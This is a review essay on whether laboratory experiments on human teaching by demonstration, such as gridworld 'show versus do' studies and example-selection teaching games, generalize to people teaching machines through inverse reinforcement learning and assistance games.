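# Ecological validity and replication of laboratory studies of human teaching behavior

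## What the experiments claim and how to judge whether they generalize

Psychologists who study teaching by demonstration distinguish doing a task from showing someone how to do it. For example, a person cooking a chicken for dinner uses the quickest method that keeps the raw meat off the other food. A person cooking the same chicken in front of a complete beginner may wash her hands at length and make sure the beginner sees it, because the beginner doesn't yet know that raw poultry is dangerous. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), the source of this example, presents a mathematical model of the difference and tests it on people.

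The general claim is that people who intend to teach choose more informative actions than people who only want the task done. Some AI designs rely on this claim. A machine that learns what people want by watching them can infer more from an action if it can assume the person chose that action to teach. If people outside the laboratory mostly just do the task, a machine that makes this assumption will infer too much from their actions.

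A literal demonstrator acts only to earn the task's reward, while a pedagogic demonstrator also chooses actions that inform the learner. A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, while a pedagogic learner assumes that she is teaching. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference between doing and teaching in terms of what a person is trying to change. Someone tying her own shoes acts only on the shoes, but someone teaching a child to tie them also acts on the child's beliefs, so she slows down, exaggerates, pauses, and repeats the steps that matter.

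An action is "informative" here if it rules out alternatives. The numbers 2, 2, 2 and the numbers 2, 18, 202 are both examples of even numbers, and a random draw (with replacement) is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

### Reward functions, gridworlds and learning by watching

To measure any of this, researchers have to specify what the demonstrator wants, and they do so with a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. The usual setting is a gridworld, a small board of tiles on which a player moves one step at a time to collect rewards. On one board that Ho and colleagues used in 2016, a yellow tile ends the round and gives points, white tiles are worth 0 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles may each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2), which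 makes eight possible reward functions. A player who only wants points takes an efficient route to the yellow tile, and that route may never touch purple even when purple is safe. A player who wants a watcher to learn which colors are safe has a reason to wander across the safe ones, and participants who were asked to show the task tended to do this.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function someone is pursuing from their actions. A program using this method starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and raises the probability of those that would make the observed actions likely. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people act when pursuing a given reward function. The standard assumption is that the demonstrator performs the task about as well as possible without considering the observer, which makes the program a literal learner.

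An example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how much a robot's conclusions can depend on whether it assumes that the person it watches is teaching. The robot is allowed on pavement and must learn whether it is also allowed on grass. A literal demonstrator who is allowed on grass uses both equally often, and one who is forbidden to walk on it always stays on the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it is a literal learner, Bayes' rule raises its probability that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. A pedagogic learner assumes that a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have walked there to show it, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty has no basis if the person was just walking to work. A literal learner watching a real teacher makes the milder mistake of concluding too little. Milli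 and Dragan proved that, when the person and the robot share one payoff, this mismatch never does worse than a pedagogic learner watching a literal demonstrator.

The model that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2016 puts the teacher's side of this in one line:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $j$ is a route across the board and $R$ is the true reward function. The right-hand side is the probability that a literal learner would assign to $R$ after watching $j$, raised to a power $\alpha$ that sets how strongly the teacher favors informative routes. At $\alpha = 0$ she picks routes at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she more reliably picks the most informative one. The formula has no separate term for how tiring or expensive the route is. The 2020 account in effect adds one by giving the demonstrator two goals at once. In its example, a father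 wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn to tie them.

### Why an assistance game gives people a reason to teach

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the demonstrator benefits from being understood, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, which researchers now also call an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Teaching and learning arise without being separate goals, because the machine's later actions count toward the human's reward and the machine acts better when it knows what she wants.

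The worked example is about making office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the machine initially treats all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. When she simply does the task, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that interprets this literally can infer only that $\theta$ is below one half, so it uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of her own turn by 0.02 and raises the value of the machine's by 4.1.

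The same calculation for other values of $\theta$ shows when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, and the even split is worth 51 in total, so the human should make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92. A literal demonstrator would do so only at exactly 0.5. The machine's estimate is therefore right more often if it expects teaching and interprets "one of each" as "roughly even" rather than "exactly even". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the machine learn quickly rather than ones that earn the most reward.

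This result applies to ideal players. The human in the model knows what the machine believed at the start and correctly works out how each of her actions will change that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves say it is infeasible in reality to program both parties to follow one agreed strategy.

Recent versions have the same structure. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's strategy maps a private preference to an action, the assistant's strategy maps the action it sees to a response, and both receive the same reward. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) assume that both players know the starting probabilities, so either can track the robot's belief. They describe the resulting behavior, in which the human teaches and the robot expects it, as consistent with modern cognitive science accounts of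 human teaching, and the laboratory evidence bears on that claim.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also answer the worry that a robot which expects teaching will go wrong with people who don't teach. In their task, the robot and the human build one of two block shapes. At one stage, shape A requires a block at the side, while shape B allows one at the side or the top. If a literal robot starts with probability $b$ on shape A, seeing a side block raises that probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$ (the same calculation as in the pavement example, with different starting odds). If $b$ is below one third, the result stays below one half, and the robot builds B whatever the human does. A robot that expects teaching takes the side block as a signal for A, so the human can correct it. They argue that this extra control is worth having however accurate the model of the human is. The argument is good for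 people who know that the signal exists, but if a person who wants shape B puts a block at the side without thinking about it, the robot will take that as a signal to build A.

### Kinds of validity and kinds of replication

Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's task, people and setting resemble the situations to which someone applies its conclusions. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who introduced the term, used it more narrowly for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses, such as an image on the retina, and the object the cue stands for. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how later writers confused this with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, in which researchers sample tasks and situations as carefully as they sample people. The modern meaning comes more from representative design than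 from the correlation.

A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, tasks and situations. A study's resemblance to everyday teaching may be a reason to expect this, but a result from a bare grid could hold for teachers everywhere, while one from a real classroom could hold for only one school. A study has internal validity if the thing the experimenter changed produced the difference found in that study. If the experimenter randomly assigns participants to read "show" or "do", and nothing else differs between the groups, then a reliable difference in their routes comes from the instruction. An experiment can establish this without showing what a warehouse worker would do when training a robot arm.

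A direct replication repeats a study with new participants and, as nearly as possible, the same procedure, so it mainly checks whether the original result was a fluke. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task or procedure. Success extends the claim to more settings, but failure is hard to interpret because either the claim or the new task may be at fault. A reanalysis examines existing data in a new way, as Milli and Dragan did when they fed the 2016 gridworld demonstrations to simulated robots. It can overturn a conclusion, but it adds no participants, so anything odd about the original sixty people can also affect its results.

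Direct replications would not show that a result generalizes, even if they all succeeded. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* reprints a passage from an earlier crisis in social psychology in which the psychologist Epstein argued that even a replicable result was unlikely to hold up across minor changes in the stimuli.

### Must an experiment resemble life?

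*In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that psychologists worry too much about this, because many experimenters never intend to generalize from the laboratory to everyday life. They may want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Where they do generalize, an artificial setting may strengthen the conclusion. The gridworlds may illustrate this. In one of them, walking onto the goal already shows the watcher where it is, so any extra effort to signal it seems unnecessary. If people make the effort anyway, the bareness of the task counts in favor of the theory. *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* (Chow, 1987) extends the defense and complains that supporters and critics still judged experiments by a view of science drawn from the behaviorists Skinner and Hull, which cognitive psychologists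 no longer held.

Holleman and colleagues argue that critics of the laboratory use the phrase "real world" without saying what they mean. They give an example from the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied how hungry cats escape from boxes. His rival Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure can't behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming a concrete fault in them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this, but they also think that experimenters who want to generalize should first say which situations the result is meant to cover, and then how the experiment represents those situations. They prefer terms like "cake-baking attention" and "waiting-room attention" to attention in real life. In a later commentary, *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) recommend Brunswik's method of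 sampling situations for doing this.

Yarkoni (2020) raises a statistical objection in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, and their error bars allow for the chance that other participants would have behaved differently. Yarkoni points out that few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalize over those too. Suppose that sixty people each play the same eight boards. The usual analysis estimates the uncertainty about how other people would play those boards, but not about how people would play other boards, let alone how they would teach in a kitchen. A researcher who concludes from this analysis that "people teach by choosing informative actions" has claimed more than it supports. Yarkoni warns that ignoring this variation can greatly inflate the rate of false positives.

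Donkin and colleagues (2021), in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*, doubt that the obvious remedy, running the experiment on more boards, is enough. They argue that generality comes from a theory that explains what the different cases have in common, and that accumulating cases is a poor substitute, particularly in psychology, where people change their behavior when their knowledge changes. The model of showing is at least a candidate for such a theory, since it ties a teacher's choice to what she thinks the learner will infer. To extend the result to a new setting, the model would have to predict what happens when her picture of the learner is vague or wrong.

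These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. Mook's defense covers the claim that people can teach through their choice of actions, which a gridworld experiment can establish. But a designer who builds a machine on the assumption that its users will teach it needs to know what those users will do, and how often. Mook's defense does not cover claims about that, so they must meet the demands of Holleman and Yarkoni in full.

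### How a laboratory task can differ from teaching a machine

To follow Holleman's advice, we have to name the situation, which here is one in which a person's actions teach a machine what she wants. A laboratory task can differ from this situation in at least seven ways.

The learner in a teaching experiment may be a person, a program, a robot in the room, or a partner the participant has only heard about. People have a lifetime of practice at guessing how another person will interpret their actions, and much less practice with software. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, whom Holleman and colleagues quote, defined ecological validity by whether participants experience the environment the investigator supposes they do. By that definition, the validity of these experiments depends partly on whether participants believe their partner is real.

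Tasks differ in how much the teacher has to convey. The colored board has eight possible reward functions, and the experimenter tells the demonstrator which one is true. Someone teaching a household robot how she likes her kitchen has an open-ended set of preferences, some of which she may never have put into words.

The effort that teaching takes also matters when judging whether a result generalizes. An extra loop around a board takes a few key presses, while an extra pass with a robot arm takes more time and physical effort. Teaching can also take mental effort. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises the possibility that, in complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to perform nearly optimally than to teach optimally, because a teacher has to consider how the robot learns as well as the task itself. How a study pays its participants matters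 too, since a bonus for the learner's success gives them more reason to put effort into teaching.

Experimenters also differ in how explicitly they ask participants to teach. In one gridworld study, participants read on-screen instructions to show their partner where the reward was. Outside the laboratory, people may receive no such request and may not know that a device is learning from what they do.

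Teaching also depends on what the teacher knows about the learner's possible beliefs, since she must know what the alternatives are to choose an action that rules them out. A participant who has already played all eight versions of a board has seen every alternative. In an assistance game, the human knows the alternatives and the machine's starting probabilities. But the owner of a new robot may have no idea what it considers possible.

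Feedback from the learner can make up for some of that ignorance. A teacher who watches the learner try the task can correct its misunderstandings, whereas one who records a demonstration and leaves has to convey everything in that demonstration. Assistance games usually let the human see what the machine does, but in the office-supplies example the human acts only once, before the machine has done anything.

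Finally, the population can vary. Participants may be online workers, students, parents, schoolteachers or engineers, and they may be meeting the learner for the first time or the hundredth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their prediction about experienced users, who have had the chance to find out which demonstrations work.

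## Gridworld experiments on demonstrating a task

In 2016, Ho and colleagues ran two gridworld experiments in which some people did a task and others showed it to a partner. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed new participants recordings from one of these experiments to find out how much an observer learns from them. *Communication in Action*, a 2021 journal article by Ho and colleagues, adds an experiment on a board where people lose points for teaching.

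### From doing to showing in three steps

The 2016 model starts with a literal demonstrator. When she is in state $s$ (a position on the board) and the reward function is $R$, she takes action $a$ with probability

$$P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ and plays perfectly from then on, with later rewards counting for less. $\lambda$ measures how careless she is. She nearly always takes the best action when it is close to zero, and moves almost at random when it is very large. The probability of a route $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

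The next step adds a literal learner, who watches the route and works backward. If every candidate reward function starts out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R')}$$

The last step applies the formula for showing given earlier, in which a pedagogic demonstrator picks her route according to what this learner would conclude from it. Each route gets a score of $P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$, and her probability of taking it is its score divided by the total for all the routes she might take. To keep the set of routes finite, Ho and colleagues included only those that were below a maximum length and that a literal demonstrator would have at least a tiny chance of taking. Within those limits, the formula allows her to walk in circles if doing so is informative, and the model does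 predict some looping.

Ho and colleagues illustrate the model with a board of six tiles and two possible goals, X and Y. A player can reach X in two steps by an outer path or an inner path, and the inner path begins with a step that someone heading for Y might also take. Suppose a literal demonstrator who wants X takes each path with probability 0.45. One who wants Y sometimes reaches X by mistake, with probability 0.02 by the outer path and 0.08 by the inner one. After seeing the outer path, the learner's belief in X is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.02), or 0.957. After the inner path, it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.08), or 0.849. Someone who only wants the reward has no reason to prefer either path, but the outer path is better evidence that the goal is X.

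How strongly a teacher should favor the outer path depends on $\alpha$. When she chooses between these two paths, she takes the outer one about 77% of the time if $\alpha$ is 10, but only 53% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1. Ho and colleagues proved that she favors the outer path for any positive $\alpha$, but the model doesn't determine how strongly, so that has to be estimated from data.

### Three goals on a plain grid

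In the simpler of the 2016 experiments, the reward was at one of three marked locations. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one from the analysis because of missing data. Everyone first practiced finding the reward without help. Participants in the Do condition then read where the reward was and went to get it, while those in the Show condition read the same information and were asked to show it to a partner. Each person played nine rounds, three for each location.

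One goal, marked "&", was up and to the right of the start. A player who goes right first could also be heading for another goal in the lower right, marked "#", so the model favors going up first. Ho and colleagues counted a round as "showing" if the player entered the & goal from the left, and used a similar rule for the third goal, "%", which a teacher should enter from above. Show participants took the disambiguating path in an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds (61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for Do participants. The difference was statistically significant (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001).

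The instruction to teach clearly changed what people did, but participants in the Show condition still took a path other than the disambiguating one in about four rounds out of ten. The choice of goal mattered nearly as much as the instruction. Across both conditions, people took the disambiguating path in an average of 1.73 rounds for the % goal and 1.15 for the & goal. The overall difference between showing and doing might well be larger or smaller on a different grid.

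For the # goal, the model predicts no difference between the two groups, but Show participants changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of their three rounds, compared with 0.26 for Do participants (p = .03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerve to signal that they are heading "directly" for the goal. The researchers tested for this pattern only after noticing it in the plotted routes, so a p-value of .03 is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, it suggests that people signal in ways the model does not capture.

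Another limitation of this experiment is that the clearer paths may not have helped any learner, because every completed route ends at the goal and so reveals it. A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' manuscript asked whether the paths had helped, but nobody measured this for the three-goal grid. The later tests with observers used other boards.

### Safe and dangerous colors

The other 2016 experiment used the board with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each color was either safe or dangerous. Here the teacher can convey which colors are safe, and the learner can use that knowledge on a new board. Sixty people took part, and 58 remained after exclusions, 29 in each condition. They practiced on all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors, learning each by trial and error and then applying it to a new layout. In the main phase, they played one round for each combination, knowing which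 colors were safe. Show participants also knew that another person would watch the recording and use it on a separate board.

Participants in the Do condition mostly took efficient routes. Those in the Show condition wandered over several safe colors, stayed on safe colored tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth across the border between two safe colors. A few routes took more than 25 steps. Ho and colleagues summarized these behaviors with three measures. Tile variety is the entropy of a person's visits to the three colors, which is higher when the visits are spread more evenly. Time on colored tiles is the share of moves that landed on a colored tile after the player had first touched one. The third measure counts returns to positions the player had already visited.

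The paper's tests use the t statistic, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard error of that difference. Readers can roughly recompute it from the averages and standard errors in the paper. The table gives the recomputed values and the ranges they could fall in, given the rounding of the printed figures.

| Measure | Do, mean (SE) | Show, mean (SE) | Printed t (sign dropped) | Recomputed t | Range allowed by rounding |
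|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile variety | 0.39 (0.03) | 0.50 (0.03) | 3.27 | 2.6 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Time on colored tiles | 0.82 (0.01) | 0.87 (0.01) | 3.14 | 3.5 | 1.9 to 8.5 |
| Revisited positions | 0.10 (0.03) | 1.38 (0.22) | 2.82 | 5.8 | 5.6 to 6.0 |

The printed t values for tile variety and time on colored tiles are consistent with their averages and standard errors, but the t value for revisited positions is not, and rounding can't explain the difference. The version Ho and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings has the same figures, so this isn't a copying error in some other version of the paper. Either value of t would be significant at the reported level (p < .01), so the conclusion that Show participants revisited more positions still holds. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a t of 2.82 corresponds to a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations and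 a t of 5.8 to about 1.5.

Another test in the same paragraph has a similar problem. Ho and colleagues found no difference in the points the two groups won, and they report a t of .026 with a p-value of 0.80. A t that small would give a p-value of about 0.98. Neither p-value is significant, so the conclusion again stays the same.

The submitted manuscript had the figures for time on colored tiles the other way around, with 0.82 for Show and 0.87 for Do. A reviewer pointed out that this contradicted the text, and the published paper has the higher figure for Show. Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings for the 2021 paper, using a similar measure and a different statistical model, and again found that Show participants visited proportionally more colored tiles, so the published order is probably right.

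### How precise are these results?

With 29 people per group, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level has 80% power only for effects of about 0.75 standard deviations. In other words, if the true difference is that large, four out of five such experiments will detect it. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, slightly fewer than half will. (The standard deviations here are for each person's average over eight rounds, so the calculation already takes the repeated rounds into account.)

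Significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect. In a sample of this size, a difference must reach about 0.53 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect of asking people to teach were 0.3 standard deviations, every significant result in the expected direction would overstate it. The reported t values imply differences of 0.86 standard deviations for tile variety and 0.82 for time on colored tiles, with 95% confidence intervals from roughly 0.3 to 1.4. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the instruction changed people's routes, but only a rough estimate of the size of the change.

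One of these effects is modest in raw terms. People who were teaching spent 87% of their later moves on colored tiles, compared with 82% for people who weren't. A machine classifying a single route as teaching or not teaching from this measure alone would often be wrong.

### Teaching or just moving more randomly?

Someone who wanders around the board visits more colors and revisits more positions, whether or not she is trying to teach, so a reviewer asked whether Show participants were simply behaving more randomly. In the published version, Ho and colleagues address this by allowing the model of doing a high $\lambda$, which lets its actions be as random as necessary. The model of showing still fitted the Show routes better, and the model of doing fitted the Do routes better.

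This answers part of the objection. The model of showing had four adjustable parameters and the model of doing had only one, and Ho and colleagues fitted them separately for each combination of reward function and condition. In the Show condition, the best value of $\alpha$ was 1 for five of the eight reward functions, and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. With so many adjustable parameters, a better fit to the Show routes is not very surprising. The better evidence is that the extra parameters didn't improve the fit to the Do routes.

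The 2018 paper made the comparison stricter by changing the model. In this version the demonstrator plans one move at a time, and each move earns her

$$R_{\text{show}} = R + \kappa\,(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward for the move, $b$ is the probability that a literal learner gives to the true reward function, and $\kappa$ is how much she cares about being understood. She will step on a dangerous tile, for example, if the gain in the learner's belief is worth more to her than the 2 points she loses. If her moves carry no information, this model reduces to the model of doing, so a standard statistical test can check whether the extra part is needed. Ho and colleagues found that it was needed for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show condition and for one of eight in the Do condition. Random wandering would not explain this pattern, because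 a more careless version of doing was already available to the simpler model.

### Jumper tiles and the cost of teaching

Participants gave up almost nothing by teaching on the colored board. A reviewer pointed out that a detour over safe tiles earned just as many points as a direct route, and the two groups ended up with about the same winnings. The experiment therefore can't show what people do when informing the learner requires a sacrifice.

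In Experiment 2a, the new experiment in the 2021 paper, participants could lose points by demonstrating. There were 80 participants, 41 in the Show condition and 39 in the Do condition. They had to reach a yellow tile worth 50 points, and they lost 1 point for every step and 10 points for stepping on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player two tiles instead of one, over whatever lay between. Within a round, the jumpers were either all strong, working three times out of four, or all weak, working once in four. All participants knew which kind they had. Show participants also knew that a partner would watch and judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and that 50 points depended on the partner's answer.

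A teacher can show her partner whether the jumpers are strong or weak by jumping often, so that the partner can count how many jumps succeed. She can also try to jump over red tiles. Because she lands on the tile whenever a jump fails, each attempt loses her an average of 2.5 points with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones. Her willingness to take that risk is evidence that the jumpers are strong, even if the jump fails, but only to a partner who considers what she was trying to do. Ho and colleagues simulated one teacher who expects her partner to reason about intentions and another who expects the partner only to count outcomes. Both jumped more than a player who was just doing the task, but only the first took more risky jumps.

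Real Show participants did both. They made about 0.7 more jumps per round than Do participants, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.0. The odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is probably the most informative of the demonstration experiments, because the model made a specific prediction that a vaguer idea of "being more demonstrative" would not have made, and because people paid for their extra moves. They had good reason to pay, however. With 50 points riding on the partner's answer and steps costing 1 point each, a selfish player would also have taught. (The model of showing even fitted the Do participants somewhat better than the model of doing on these boards, although the improvement was far greater for Show participants.)

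### What observers learned

In 2016, Ho and colleagues ran the earliest test of whether informative routes help a learner. They gave the routes from the colored board to Maximum-Likelihood IRL, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a numerical weight for each color until the observed route becomes as probable as possible. Although this algorithm is a literal learner, it recovered the true weights better from Show routes than from Do routes. The paper plots the average distances from the true weights but reports no significance test.

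Ho and colleagues also stopped the program from giving any color a positive weight. This restriction may matter a good deal for showing. A literal learner that sees someone circle repeatedly over a cyan tile could infer that cyan is worth points, when the person only meant that it is harmless. The restriction prevents this mistake, but a robot in a kitchen would not usually be told in advance that nothing except the final goal can be good.

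The 2018 experiment, which the 2021 paper includes as Experiment 1b, used human observers. The 58 demonstrators had each recorded eight rounds, for a total of 464 recordings. Each observer watched one recording and judged whether each of the three colors was safe or dangerous. Half of the observers also read that the demonstrator was trying to show which colors were safe and knew someone was watching. Two observers saw each recording under each set of instructions, so there were 1,856 observers in all.

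Observers did better with Show recordings. The 2018 paper says that showing increased accuracy "by 1.5 times", and that telling observers about the teaching increased it by 1.14 times. These numbers are odds ratios, so they multiply the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentage of correct answers. If observers of Do recordings were right about 75% of the time, for instance, their odds would be 3 to 1. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 1, or 82% correct. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 77%. (Taken literally, 1.5 times 75% would be more than 100%.)

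The large number of observers makes the effect of showing look more precise than it is. If a few Show participants happened to be excellent teachers, recruiting more observers would not reduce their influence on the result. The analysis accounts for this by treating demonstrators as a sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.2 to 1.85. The effect of telling observers about the teaching only just reached statistical significance.

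In Experiment 2b, Ho and colleagues recruited 320 observers for the jumper boards, four for each of the 80 demonstrators. Each observer watched all 16 of one demonstrator's rounds. The odds of a correct answer were again higher with Show recordings. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.31, but its printed coefficient, 0.90, corresponds to 2.46. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would reach 87% with one figure and 88% with the other. Telling observers that their partner was trying to teach them had no detectable effect here (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.2).

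For someone designing a machine learner, this contrast may be the most useful result in the three papers. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's behavior, and a literal learner got much of it. Knowing that the demonstrator was teaching, which a pedagogic learner is supposed to exploit, added a small benefit on the colored board and no detectable benefit on the jumper boards. Ho and colleagues suggest that the jumper task left little room for an added benefit because there were only two possible answers and the Show recordings were already much clearer than the others. Their simulated observers showed the same lack of effect. Knowing that the demonstrator is teaching could matter more when there are many possible answers and each demonstration leaves most of them open.

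Observers' confidence is a reason for some caution about pedagogic learners. On the colored board, being told that the partner was teaching raised confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as seeing a Show recording (3.3 points), but it improved accuracy much less. Observers who wrongly believed that a Do participant was teaching them did not become measurably less accurate, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect because the relevant interaction has a standard error larger than its estimate.

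### What the designs establish

The experiments establish that the Show condition caused people to take different routes on these boards. (Participants were "split" into conditions, according to the papers, which presumably means at random.) But the condition combined a request to teach, a partner who would watch, and in most cases a share in the partner's success. We can't tell from these experiments which of these produced the effect, or what people would do if they knew only that someone was watching.

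The demonstrators used ten board layouts: one with three goals, one with colored tiles and eight with jumpers. The 2021 analyses allow some boards or reward functions to produce more of a behavior than others. They don't allow the effect of showing to vary from board to board, which would be necessary to meet Yarkoni's objection to generalizing from a few stimuli. The observer data suggest that such differences can be large. On the colored board, observers' accuracy varied more from one reward function to another than between Show and Do recordings.

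The learner on these boards was also unusually easy to teach. Demonstrators had practiced with every possible answer and could assume that their partners had no prior opinion. Ho and colleagues noted in 2018 that their model treats the learner's beliefs as known with certainty, which "is rarely the case" in reality. Demonstrators also got no feedback from their partners.

The teacher and learner also looked at the same board from above. *Show or Tell?* describes this shared view as typical of research on teaching, and reports a cooperative game in which teacher and learner sometimes perceived different things. Demonstrations were more robust to these differences than verbal explanations, but were less likely to convey nuanced information. This second finding makes it hard to extend the gridworld results to complicated preferences, because the gridworld teachers only had to convey which colors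 were safe and which were dangerous.

Demonstrators in the gridworlds couldn't speak, either. Outside the laboratory, a person who wanted someone to know that purple tiles were safe would probably say so. In a series of live multiplayer experiments, the first with 416 participants, Sumers, Ho and colleagues studied the choice between teaching concepts by demonstration and teaching them in words. People in the gridworlds may loop back and forth over a purple tile because the experimenter has ruled out speaking, which is easier. The gridworld experiments can show that people can communicate through their choice of route, but not how often they would do so if they could talk.

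## Experiments on teaching a concept by choosing examples

Ho and colleagues adapted their model of showing from research in which the teacher performs no task at all. She knows a concept that the learner doesn't know, and she picks examples of it. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, ran three experiments of this kind, which they call teaching games. Their model consists of two linked equations:

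$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is a concept, $d$ is a set of examples, and $P(h)$ is the probability the learner gave the concept before seeing the examples. The first equation is the formula for showing, with examples in place of routes. The second describes a pedagogic learner. Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so the calculation starts with a teacher who picks true examples at random. It then computes what a learner would conclude from them, what a teacher would choose for that learner, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

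A small game like the one in their appendix illustrates the first round. Three squares sit in a row, and the concept is an unbroken run of one, two or three of them, which makes six possible concepts. The teacher may label two squares as inside or outside the run. Suppose the concept is all three squares. If she labels the left and middle squares as inside, the learner can't tell whether the right one belongs, and gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2. The same is true if she labels the middle and right squares. If she labels the two ends, only the correct answer is possible, so the learner gives it a probability of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, she chooses the ends with probability 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 1/2, compared with 1/3 if she chose at random. Shafto and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 in all three experiments, so they couldn't improve the fit by adjusting it.

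### Rectangles, lines and causes

In the first experiment, 18 of the 73 undergraduates acted as teachers. Each teacher saw a rectangle on a square board and clicked on points to help a learner work out where it was. A green circle appeared if the click was inside the rectangle and a red X if it was outside. The main analysis covers the 30 rectangles for which each teacher chose two points. The model predicts that teachers will place points inside the rectangle near opposite corners and points outside it just beyond the edge.

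Teachers placed most of their inside points in the rectangle's corners and most of their outside points close to the rectangle. Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into nine cells and compared the density of inside points in the four corner cells with the density in the other five. The corners had a share of 0.87, where even scattering would give 0.50. For points outside the rectangle, the nearest of three bands had a share of 0.97.

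No learner saw these points, however. Participants in the learning part saw points that the experimenters had generated, and were told that a teacher had chosen them. When both points were inside the rectangle, these learners tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, as the model predicts. A comparison group didn't, but its members had picked their own points to ask about, so the two groups differed in more than whether they believed a teacher had chosen the points.

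In the second experiment, 28 undergraduates saw 27 cards, each with a line 8 to 22 millimeters long. Most of the lines were close to the average of 14.5. The participants had to pick three cards to teach someone which lengths were typical. The model favors one short line, one medium and one long, and nearly half of the participants chose such a set. Shafto and colleagues counted the six shortest lines as short and the six longest as long, so three cards drawn at random would give this mixture about 18% of the time. The model fitted the choices much better than random selection did (χ² = 69.04, p < .001), but random selection is a weak baseline, and about half of the participants chose a different mixture.

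Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged which lengths belonged to the category. Some saw cards a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones, and within each group the experimenters varied what they said about where the cards came from. People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards generalized less broadly. This is better evidence than the rectangle game that learners take a teacher's intentions into account, because the experimenters varied what they told people separately from the cards they showed them.

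Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, found a similar preference with pictures of invented creatures that change gradually from one form into another. When 24 adults could pick three pictures to teach a species, they most often chose the two extremes and the midpoint. They agreed less when they could pick only one. They chose the midpoint most often, in 26% of trials, followed by the two extremes.

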